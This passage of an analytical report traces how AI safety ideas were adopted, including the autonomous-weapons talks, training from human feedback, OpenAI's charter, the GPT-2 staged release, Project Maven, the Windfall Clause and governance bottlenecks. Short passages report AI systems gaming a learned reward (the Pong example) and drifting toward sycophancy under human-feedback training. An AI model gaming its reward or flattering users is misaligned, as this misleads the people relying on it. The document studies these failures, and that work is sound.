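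The main forum for discussing autonomous weapons was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons with especially cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its member states agreed in late 2013 to start talks, less than a year after the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban, and about 4,500 AI and robotics researchers eventually signed it, according to Belfield. The letter can't have started the talks, because governments had agreed to them some 18 months earlier.

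Researchers' involvement may have helped to keep the UN talks going. Researchers spoke privately with diplomats, and Belfield credits them with anticipating the positions of different national delegations. A second open letter followed when the member states replaced their informal meetings with a more formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts. Belfield argues that AI researchers played key roles in setting up the UN process and in its later work. The events he describes fit that claim, but they would also fit if disarmament groups and sympathetic governments drove the process and researchers lent it scientific authority.

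Researchers succeeded more quickly with an organisation that needed their cooperation. In April 2018, 50 of them announced a boycott of KAIST, a leading South Korean university, because they feared that one of its centres was developing autonomous weapons with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons. The researchers could withhold collaboration that the university valued, but they had no similar leverage over the Russian or American armed forces.

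In 2019 the convention's members adopted non-binding guiding principles, including one that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. The principle of human responsibility therefore reached level two, but the proposed ban remained at level one because the principles do not ban anything.

Belfield thought in 2020 that the prospects of the campaign against autonomous weapons looked similar to those of the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions at the same stage. This now looks too hopeful, because campaigners against landmines organised internationally in 1992 and had a treaty by 1997, while the campaign against autonomous weapons is in its fourteenth year. Belfield himself identified one disadvantage, which is that there are few figures on the harm these weapons do until armies use them widely. Campaigners against landmines could point to thousands of people who had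 lost limbs.

The forum was another obstacle because the convention works by consensus, which lets a single government block an agreement. Supporters of the landmine and cluster-munition bans negotiated their treaties outside it, without some of the main military powers. Opponents of autonomous weapons could do the same, but if the countries that build the most advanced weapons stayed out, the treaty would mainly restrict countries that don't build them.

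The UN secretary-general called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026, but none exists as of October 2026. The Group of Governmental Experts is to work out what an international agreement might contain and report to the convention's 2026 review conference, but its members have not settled whether the agreement should be legally binding.

The United States and China have agreed on one much narrower limit. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the Carnegie Endowment reports. Their statement does not cover the conventional weapons that the 2015 letter was about.

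## What did AI companies take up?

AI companies took up several of the research community's ideas before 2023. One of them, training AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, became a standard part of building chatbots because it made the products better. Staff who belonged to the research community brought in other ideas, as at OpenAI, and pressure from employees led companies to adopt others, as at Google. Hardly any of these practices were binding, and companies have since dropped some of them.

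### Training from human feedback

An AI system that learns by trial and error needs a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. In a computer game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how clean a table is. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed learning the reward from people instead. They linked the problem to the concerns that *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had raised about badly specified goals.

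In their method, three things happen at the same time. The system acts, trying to earn as much predicted reward as it can. A person watches pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then adjusts its predictions to fit the person's choices. If the model gives clips A and B total rewards of R(A) and R(B), it predicts that the person will prefer A with probability

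e<sup>R(A)</sup> / (e<sup>R(A)</sup> + e<sup>R(B)</sup>)

People should choose a clip with a reward of 2 over a clip with a reward of 1 about 73% of the time. If they keep choosing the second clip, training raises its reward.

With 700 comparisons, simulated robots did nearly as well on eight tasks as robots that received the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the system had improved a lot at most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

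The method was cheap, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would have cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. It could also go wrong in the way safety researchers feared. In one test, a program with access to the true score replaced the human judges and gave all its feedback at the start of training. A system playing Pong then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

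OpenAI applied the method to language models, first for tasks such as summarising text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then used it on GPT-3, which had learned to predict the next word on web pages and often ignored what users asked for. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, and the training had three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, many of which came from OpenAI's customers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
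2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
3. The language model practised on more prompts, with the reward model scoring its answers.

The contractors who helped train InstructGPT preferred it to the original GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had not helped with the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

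The gains in safety were more mixed. On tasks that required answering from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but it was no better on two tests of bias. Training also made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a decline that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues reversed much of this decline by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training data.

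Companies are much more likely to adopt a method with a low alignment tax, because they give up little by using it. In this case, OpenAI also gained a product that customers preferred. It made InstructGPT the default model for its customers in January 2022 and used nearly the same method for ChatGPT that November. Anthropic and DeepMind also trained chatbots on human feedback in 2022, so by the end of the year the method had reached level four, working practice, at three leading companies.

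The evidence that safety research contributed is stronger here than for any of the laws and strategies described earlier. Paul Christiano and Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 and the 2022 papers, and the 2022 paper cites the 2017 one as the source of its method. The basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues credit earlier researchers with learning rewards from human preferences on simpler problems, and describe their own contribution as making it work at a much larger scale.

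InstructGPT also left the community's hardest problem unsolved. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model with the preferences of their contractors and researchers, which is much narrower than aligning it with human values. A contractor can tell whether a summary is good but may not notice a hidden flaw in a long piece of code. If contractors can't spot such flaws, the reward model will learn to reward flawed code.

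Companies went on to favour safety research that suited their business. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate research up to early 2025 increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while work on bias had moved almost entirely to universities. Training a system to win people's approval predictably risks sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter its users, but they say alignment research had overlooked this and other side effects.

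### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI published its charter in 2018, when its staff included Christiano and several other leading safety researchers. The charter addressed one of the community's main fears, that companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would skip safety precautions. OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It suggested that this would typically apply when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

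This was more specific than anything in the Asilomar principles, but OpenAI kept every important decision for itself. It would judge whether a rival was careful enough to deserve help and how close the rival was to success, and would work out the terms case by case. A company that didn't want to stop could simply judge the rival's safety work inadequate.

The charter also gave OpenAI a reason to compete. It said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocacy alone would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society. OpenAI could keep both commitments only if it could tell when to switch from one to the other, and its managers and investors would have had strong reasons to delay.

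OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research, and within a year it was holding back a language model.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several coherent paragraphs. It had trained four versions but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

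Miles Brundage, who worked on OpenAI's policy team, had been a lead author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* the year before. That report suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and consider sharing it with selected people first. OpenAI now did both. It gave the larger models to four university groups. One at Cornell tested whether people believed the generated text, and one at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use it.

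OpenAI intended these findings to affect each release decision. It said in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. The Cornell group found that the model improved less and less at fooling people as it got larger, which made the final release look less risky.

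Many academics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Nolan (2025) writes in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that some suspected a publicity stunt to hype the model. OpenAI had given a few news outlets limited access to a demonstration version. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

Other researchers could also build the model themselves. A student in Munich recreated GPT-2 and decided not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University released a similar model, partly to show that replication was possible. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would not work for long against people determined to copy a model. The delay may still have given people some months to prepare.

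OpenAI monitored for misuse and found people discussing it on public forums, but no sign that they had the skills or plans to carry it out. The discussions had declined by mid-May. This only partly supports the critics, because Solaiman and colleagues warned that they could not easily observe skilled criminals or governments, and much of their monitoring took place before the largest model was public.

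A few other organisations became more cautious. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released their text generator, GROVER, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. OpenAI had chosen its own partners for GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposed that a neutral board should decide who gets early access to a model, so that outside auditors could criticise the model without fear of losing access.

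Irene Solaiman returned to the subject after leaving OpenAI. Her paper *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) noted that some researchers still recommended staged release, but that it could fail if a model leaked. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a website before releasing the model itself, and somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

People who took part in the GPT-2 decision now disagree about what it meant. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It said it had since learned to release systems gradually and improve their safety through experience, which it calls iterative deployment. Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, replied that the GPT-2 release had followed exactly that approach,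 and that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap. According to Nolan, Brundage thought the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would hold anything back.

The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the history. They give spam, impersonation and disinformation as reasons for the delay, and they describe using what OpenAI learned from smaller models to decide about larger ones. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, partly agrees with Brundage in *Our principles*. He says that GPT-2 led the company to discover iterative deployment, but he also calls the original concern "a misplaced worry".

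GPT-2 turned out to do little harm, but whether OpenAI's worry was misplaced depends on what it could have known in February 2019. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that because AI is improving exponentially, a company that waits for visible harm before acting will act too late.

### The deployment practices of 2022

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, published the *Joint Recommendation for Language Model Deployment*, a list of good practices. They recommended that companies publish rules on how customers may use a model, enforce those rules, test models for weaknesses and reduce harmful behaviour, for instance by training on human feedback. On working conditions, they recommended that people who review a model's output be able to opt out of a given task.

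VentureBeat reported that Anthropic, Google's cloud business, CSET and a Stanford research centre supported the list, and suggested that an industry consensus might be emerging. The supporters included several competing companies, but agreement was easy because the list put little burden on them. A company that sells a language model wants rules against spam and fraud anyway, since customers who break them can damage its reputation.

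OpenAI's *Best Practices For Deploying Language Models* described its list of recommendations as preliminary. It did not require models to pass any test before release or name anyone to check whether companies followed it. As a joint document it reached level two, although individual companies were already doing some of what it recommended. The companies' later safety frameworks went further by naming dangerous capabilities to test for.

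### Project Maven and employees' bargaining power

Google's employees had more success changing a decision their managers had already made. In March 2018 the press revealed that Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 3,000 employees signed a letter in April asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war. In June Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles.

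The employees didn't get everything they had asked for. Google finished the existing contract, and its principles ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other work for the armed forces. In October Google also withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications, so the employees may not have been the only reason.

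Belfield explains the employees' success through bargaining power, which is the ability to make disagreement costly for the other side while avoiding or absorbing the costs to oneself. He takes five factors from labour economics:

- The product. Google's services need constant maintenance, and the public uses them directly, so bad publicity hurts. Palantir, a data company that depends on a few large clients, has less to fear from public opinion.
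- The rules of bargaining. These favoured Google, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed agreements not to discuss their work.
- The way the company works. It depended on highly skilled people and could not carry on with a skeleton staff.
- The labour market. Companies wanted more AI specialists than they could find, and people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year.
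- Commitment. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers could "vote with their feet" because there were too few of them to meet demand. The KAIST boycott worked for much the same reason.

The five factors are less useful for explaining why only some campaigns succeeded. Employees at Microsoft and Amazon were also highly skilled and hard to replace, but Belfield writes that their 2018 letters about work for American immigration and border agencies had much less clear results. Project Maven may have been an easier target because Google could give up one contract without changing its main business.

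Employees also had to protest each new project separately. Two months after Google gave in to protests over Maven, its employees learned that it was secretly building a censored search engine for China. Two of them complained that it was "ethics whack-a-mole" to rely on staff to stop such projects one at a time.

AI safety research probably had little to do with the Maven campaign. The letter was about war and Google's reputation, and it didn't depend on any finding about how AI systems fail. The campaign is evidence that employees could influence a company when they cared about a proposal, but few of the AI safety community's proposals inspired such feeling.

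### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause had no such support. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report for GovAI, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away a large share of any extreme profits. A shorter paper with the same title (2019) defines these as profits a company could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and in particular people harmed by the new technology.

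The promise would cost a company nothing for years, and perhaps forever. If the clause applied only to annual profits above 1% of the world's economic output, a company would owe nothing until its profits exceeded $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever achieved. *Democratising AI* (2023) presents the clause as a voluntary middle course for sharing AI profits, because governments might not be able to tax such large profits effectively.

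No AI company is known to have adopted the clause by October 2026. Cullen O'Keefe was already using an OpenAI address when the report came out, and the team planned to discuss the idea with OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, so a lack of contacts doesn't explain this. The report offered the clause partly to start a debate, so the team may not have expected companies to sign quickly.

Investors had good reason to object. People buy shares in an AI company partly for the small chance of an enormous profit, and the clause would require the company to give much of that profit away. They could instead invest in a rival that hadn't signed. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company could donate shares instead of cash and let new investors collect their returns first. That would make it easier to raise money after signing, but existing owners would still give up part of their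 company.

OpenAI had already done something similar. When it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped how much investors could earn and said that anything above the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled the arm. OpenAI announced this before either paper on the Windfall Clause came out, so the arrangement can't count as uptake of them. Unlike the clause, the arrangement also helped OpenAI raise money, since a non-profit could not have offered investors any return.

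### What bound the companies, and what they dropped

The Windfall Clause was meant to be a contract that others could enforce against the company, whereas companies were free to drop the practices they did adopt.

| Practice | Did it bind the company? | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | No | In wide use, alongside newer methods |
| OpenAI's charter | No | Not withdrawn, but OpenAI's newer principles leave out the promise to assist a rival |
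| Staged release of GPT-2 | No | Completed in 2019; OpenAI still favours gradual deployment |
| Joint recommendation of 2022 | No | No binding version followed |
| Google's AI principles | No | Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025 |
| Windfall Clause | It would have | No known adopter |

Some of these practices created legal duties, but only for people outside the companies. OpenAI made some of the groups that studied GPT-2 sign an agreement not to use it commercially. The usage rules in the 2022 recommendation also applied to customers, who could lose access for breaking them.

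OpenAI's non-profit status was the main exception. Its articles of incorporation committed it to benefiting humanity, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that purpose. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the non-profit could cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), OpenAI's leaders later proposed that the non-profit sell its control of the business, which they said was necessary to attract more investment. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* urged the two attorneys general to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the non-profit would keep control. The company completed its restructuring that October, which left the non-profit in charge but removed the cap on investors' profits.

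The change also made it harder to hold OpenAI to its original concern with safety. In 2016 and 2017, its mission statement included helping the world build safe AI. Neither the non-profit nor the business now mentions safety explicitly in its mission, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it, according to the academic Alnoor Ebrahim, quoted in Fortune (2026).

The status of the charter's promise to assist a rival is less clear. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but Altman did not repeat the promise when he set out five new principles that April. He wrote only that OpenAI expected to need periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guided its work.

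Google changed its position more openly. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and kept the contract. In February 2025 it removed from its AI principles the pledge not to build weapons. Hassabis, who had said six years earlier that researchers could vote with their feet, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI.

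## Did the community have concrete proposals, and people to carry them?

By the end of 2022 the community had published a few proposals that a government could have acted on, mostly about chips and the EU's AI Act. It had very little to offer an American official who wanted to regulate the development of powerful AI systems. Some people in the field think the community didn't influence policy more because it didn't know what to ask for, and others think it had too few people to make its case.

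### The cost of sign uncertainty

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was well placed to say what the community wanted. In a 2020 essay for the organization, he wrote that it was hard to know which intermediate goals would make good outcomes from transformative AI more likely. For example, speeding up AI development might help, because people cooperate more easily when the economy is growing fast, or it might leave too little time to work out how to make AI safe.

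Muehlhauser's example of a $1 million grant, described earlier, also shows how this kind of doubt raises the cost per unit of benefit. With no risk of harm, the grant yields 0.4 × 100 = 40 units of benefit on average, at $25,000 a unit. With a 20% chance of losing 100 units, it yields (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units on average, at $50,000 a unit.

The riskier grant is still twice as likely to do a lot of good as a lot of harm, but a funder willing to pay at most $40,000 a unit would turn it down. The 20% chance of harm lowers the grant's expected value as much as halving its chance of success would, and a 40% chance of harm would reduce it to zero. Open Philanthropy was happy to back projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few would succeed spectacularly. That approach works much better when unsuccessful projects merely fail than when they do harm, and Muehlhauser encountered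 uncertainty about whether work would help or harm more often in governance than in technical safety research.

Muehlhauser's essay named a few goals that Open Philanthropy supported, such as better methods for ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe and secure. But he admitted in a footnote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list, because its expectations kept changing.

Muehlhauser's opinion of American subsidies for chip factories shows how quickly a view could change. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (2023), he wrote that he had weakly favoured such subsidies a year earlier but now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner. He added that more analysis could change his mind again. During that year, Congress had approved tens of billions of dollars for chip subsidies.

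### The three bottlenecks

In July 2021 Muehlhauser gave a more personal account on the Effective Altruism Forum, under his username. lukeprog (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, described three bottlenecks that had kept Open Philanthropy from spending money on governance as quickly as it wanted:

1. Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism. He guessed that a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and far fewer had the skills and experience to work on AI governance.
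2. Nobody knew which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, or even which would do more good than harm.
3. It was hard to hand the question to outsiders. Researchers who did not think about the very long term would often approach it differently, so he struggled to define projects that they could usefully do.

The lack of clear goals and the shortage of longtermists made each other worse. Open Philanthropy needed longtermists to work out the goals, but there were too few to do it. With a clear list, it could have paid any competent think tank to pursue the goals, whatever the think tank's staff believed about the distant future.

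Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people. They agreed on very little, including whether faster AI progress made extinction more or less likely. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because the number of experienced people in the field had grown. Open Philanthropy didn't need a consensus to act, but he believed this disagreement reflected real ignorance.

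He therefore advised people to keep studying the problem and to build skills and credibility, for example in government or at a leading AI company, so that they would be well placed during an "AI crunch time", when people might make the most important decisions about AI. If that period came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. This was sensible advice for people who did not know what to ask for, but it gave them little reason to start drafting laws. By April 2023, many people were asking Muehlhauser for policy ideas.

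### Whether anyone had tried

Less than a day after lukeprog's post appeared, a forum user called weeatquince, who had helped governments with long-term decisions, questioned its claim that several people had tried to identify good goals and found it very hard. weeatquince thought a serious attempt would have included published lists of possible goals, plans for different scenarios and crisis role-playing exercises, but had seen very little of this. People at organisations such as GovAI, CSET and the Future of Life Institute had repeatedly said that nobody was doing policy research, or that it was some other organisation's job.

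weeatquince had also found it fairly easy to identify a useful goal, which was to make sure that the people with power over AI were well equipped to make good decisions. Specific policies followed from it, such as making clear who is responsible when armed forces buy AI systems.

Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private over the years, but that it usually convinced only those who already agreed with its conclusions. Experts disagreed even about the value of making governments better informed about AI, although some of the doubters thought it would make little difference rather than do harm.

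Both accounts could be true, because private work that persuades nobody looks much like no work at all to outsiders. Keeping the work private also meant that officials and experts from other fields could not improve it. The two people in this exchange also applied different tests. Muehlhauser had to decide whether a goal was among the best uses of a funder's money, while a government could clarify who was responsible for military AI without first settling how AI might cause extinction.

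Open Philanthropy later paid for a more systematic attempt. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The community evidently had many candidate goals, but just before ChatGPT's release it was still asking its own members which ones to support.

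The goals were also broader than policy proposals. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as less specific than a particular intervention, and gave the example of developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. An official would still have had to decide what to do about each goal. When the think tank announced the survey in March 2023, readers had to request access even to the summary of the results, although it approved every request.

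### Proposals from before 2023

The argument continued on another forum after the release of ChatGPT. One participant said that until recently governance researchers had very few requests for governments, and invited others to share good collections of proposals from before 2022. This participant knew of someone who was gaining influence in the US government but left to do research because the community had nothing to ask the government for.

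Another participant thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led officials to ask for proposals, and that research had not suddenly supplied the answers. A third said people were mostly sharing ideas they already had, and that even in 2023 few of these were concrete, by which this person meant close to the wording of a bill, a treaty or an executive order.

The table lists some proposals published before 2023 that are specific enough to test these claims.

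| Date | Proposal | Who could have acted | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A ban on autonomous weapons | National governments | A treaty text and an agreed definition |
| 2020 | The Windfall Clause, a promise to share extreme profits | AI companies | Wording for a contract or company charter |
| April 2020 | Refusing licences to sell China machines that can print chips of 45 nm or smaller | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan | Agreement between the three governments |
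| April 2020 | Sharing information about AI incidents | AI developers | Who reports what, to whom and by when |
| 2021 | A promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for discussing minimum safety standards | The US government | The text of the promise |
| July 2021 | Seventeen kinds of safeguard for high-stakes AI projects | Mainly AI companies | Detail, and a decision about which mattered most |
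| May 2022 | Replacement articles for the EU's AI Act | EU legislators | Mainly political support |

The community clearly had some usable proposals, and in two cases the researchers only had to say how to use legal processes that others had already set up. The three governments could have followed CSET's advice through the export licences they already required. The Future of Life Institute had drafted articles for a law that was already under negotiation.

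The other proposals needed more work from whoever took them up. None of those in the table specified how an American agency should oversee the training or release of a powerful AI system. The closest was the list of 17 safeguards, which included secure hardware for storing AI models, background checks on staff, protection for whistleblowers and automatic fail-safes. But Muehlhauser listed these in a footnote to his 2021 post, as examples of how a company might use several layers of protection.

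In another footnote to the same post, Muehlhauser praised CSET's work on the chip supply chain and "related policy options" as especially informative. He therefore knew that specific proposals existed when he wrote that the field lacked clarity, but he had too few that he could confidently expect to do more good than harm.

In April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Muehlhauser listed twelve things the US government could do that he now tentatively thought would reduce the risk. They included a licence for developing the most advanced AI models, a register of advanced chips, independent testing, compulsory incident reports and an emergency off switch for large computing clusters. But he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had still worked out any of them in enough detail to put into effect immediately. Experts had begun to draft details for most of them.

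The forum participant with the strictest definition of "concrete" suggested three reasons why so few people had written such details earlier. Somebody drafting a bill has to choose which agency will do the work and defend that choice, while an academic can recommend an idea and then list reasons it might be wrong. Many researchers found questions about agencies dull. Fear that newcomers would write harmful bills also discouraged some people who might have written good ones.

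### Agreement on what companies should do

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and 51 replied (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice and 4.6% disagreed. Support reached 98% for several, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and outside audits of models. These results seem at first to contradict Muehlhauser's account of a divided field.

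Schuett and colleagues suspected that more people agreed because the statements were abstract and didn't specify how a company should carry out each practice. They considered the abstract wording an advantage, since it showed which ideas had enough support to be worth developing. But two people can both favour outside audits even if one wants a government inspector with the power to block a release and the other wants a consultant whom the company chooses and pays.

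Schuett and colleagues asked survey respondents whether they agreed that companies should register large training runs in advance with "an appropriate state actor". Agreement averaged 1.1 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.9 for risk assessments before release. Schuett and colleagues had deliberately not said which part of government they meant, though a bill would have had to name the agency, and they guessed that the omission left respondents unsure.

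The choice of experts may also have raised agreement. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and GovAI had chosen people with a record in safety and governance, most likely favouring those it already knew. Respondents from AI companies agreed more on average than those from universities or civil society. They seemed less keen on telling a government before releasing a powerful model, scoring the idea 0.5 compared with 1.5 among academics, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

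In the survey, Schuett and colleagues also asked an easier question than the one Muehlhauser had struggled with, since it is easier to agree that companies should test for dangerous capabilities than on whether AI should develop faster or slower. They took many of the practices from the existing literature or from what companies already did, so experts might well have supported many of them in 2022 too. If so, the community could have offered governments a list of widely supported company practices before ChatGPT, although officials would still have had to turn each one into a rule.

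### Researchers and advocates in 2025

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, argued in 2025 that the AI governance field already had more good ideas than it could use and too few people presenting them to politicians. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

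He counted people using organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted them by job title. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, while people in government relations or communications counted as advocates. He split managers' time between the two groups where necessary and divided support staff in proportion. He left out technical safety researchers, people who worked on recruitment or fundraising for the field, professors without a link to a policy institute, and government employees.

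Green-Lowe was confident that the true ratio was between 3 and 4, but this is hard to check because he did not publish his list of names. He said some organisations preferred not to draw attention to their interest in catastrophic risks. He also made quick judgements about who worked on AI governance.

He excluded 22 people at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and this lowered the ratio. He also excluded the ten people at his own organisation, because it was short of money and he expected them to lose their jobs. That raised the ratio, which would have been about 3.1 if all ten had counted as advocates.

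Many researchers also meet officials. Green-Lowe considered a case in which every researcher spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional. That would add the equivalent of ten advocates and subtract the equivalent of 20 researchers, leaving roughly 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one.

He argued for changing the balance because he thought research mattered mainly when advocates used it to persuade politicians to change the rules for AI companies. On this view, a researcher is like a surveyor. A crew of 1,000 builders benefits greatly from one, because a better layout helps all of them, but a crew of two would get more done if both built houses. Before a paper that compares general approaches to regulation can change the rules, somebody must turn it into a proposal, somebody else must draft the bill, and an advocate must then find a politician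 willing to sponsor it.

Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since most of the field's big funders had refused to support his group. But researchers could have followed his advice with little difficulty. He wanted them to draft bills, contracts and official letters, or at least to say which agency should act and how many staff it would need. He pointed out that American law limits lobbying by charities but lets them take a firm position in their research if they present the facts fully and fairly.

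### Orphaned policies

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned policies" that he thought nobody had adequately developed or promoted. Several dated from before 2023. The Windfall Clause had tax-like brackets for different levels of profit but no sample wording for a company's charter. He also knew of nobody who had drafted a promise not to prosecute companies for discussing safety standards, or asked the responsible official to sign one. Other entries were partly newer, including compulsory insurance for AI developers, a crisis hotline between governments and ways of monitoring large collections of chips.

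His list supports both explanations. As he said, nobody was promoting these policies, but an advocate for the Windfall Clause in 2021 would also have had no text to show a company.

One reader objected that a healthy field should propose far more policies than it drafts, because a few policies probably account for most of the possible benefit, and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. The reader, who was not a policy professional, quickly went through the list of eleven and thought only four were clearly good, one of them not urgent. The reader worried, for example, that making it easier for AI researchers to move to the United States might help spies, and that insurance might make companies more careless.

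This is again the problem of sign uncertainty, since a field that cannot tell which of its ideas would do harm has good reason to promote them slowly. Green-Lowe accepted that people should propose perhaps five or ten times as many ideas as they draft into law. He objected to spending five or ten times as much time on proposing them, because coming up with an idea should take much less time than drafting a law. He thought the best policies were already good enough to improve on a situation where companies faced almost no rules. Neither he nor the reader knew of an organisation that specialised in turning the field's general proposals into draft laws.

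### The balance before 2023

Green-Lowe's count describes 2025, after the field had grown a great deal, so it can't establish the ratio in 2022. He also thought the emphasis on research had been right a decade earlier, when people were still founding the field.

McAleese's count of 86 non-technical FTE in 2022 doesn't separate researchers from advocates, but the largest non-technical employers outside the AI companies, CSET and GovAI, were research organisations. The 22 grants that Open Philanthropy had classed by 2020 as almost entirely for governance went mostly to universities, think tanks, consultancies and individual researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaigning group, received a grant that was only partly for governance. Some of the think tanks trained and advised officials, which is different from asking them to pass a particular law.

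The Future of Life Institute had a team of only three in Brussels in 2021, but a count of advocates would miss some of the people who mattered most. Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny helped bring CSET's ideas about chips into the White House by taking jobs there, and Green-Lowe's method would have stopped counting them once they joined the government.

Contact with Congress seems to have been much rarer. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Orpheus and hath, describes how Orpheus, who worked at the non-profit Center for AI Safety, consulted between 10 and 20 people in AI governance when beginning to think about going to Washington in spring 2023. The vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff, and a few had done so but not about AI risk. Many said that such meetings were important and that hardly anyone was holding them, while one fairly prominent person told Orpheus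 not to go.

This was a small group of one person's contacts. But it is closer to the period before 2023 than Green-Lowe's count, and few people could have gained and then lost experience of Congress in the few months since ChatGPT's release.

Orpheus went anyway and had 50 to 70 meetings in May and June, mostly arranged through unsolicited emails. The staffers were more open to talk of extinction than Orpheus had expected, and about a tenth of their offices were considering legislation on AI. Interest in AI was unusually high by then, so the same emails might have got fewer replies in 2022. Many of the staffers asked whether Orpheus had a draft bill, particularly for licensing advanced AI. Orpheus and hath write that Orpheus instead sent them a paper of more than 20 pages after the meetings.

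## Why were some proposals taken up and others not?

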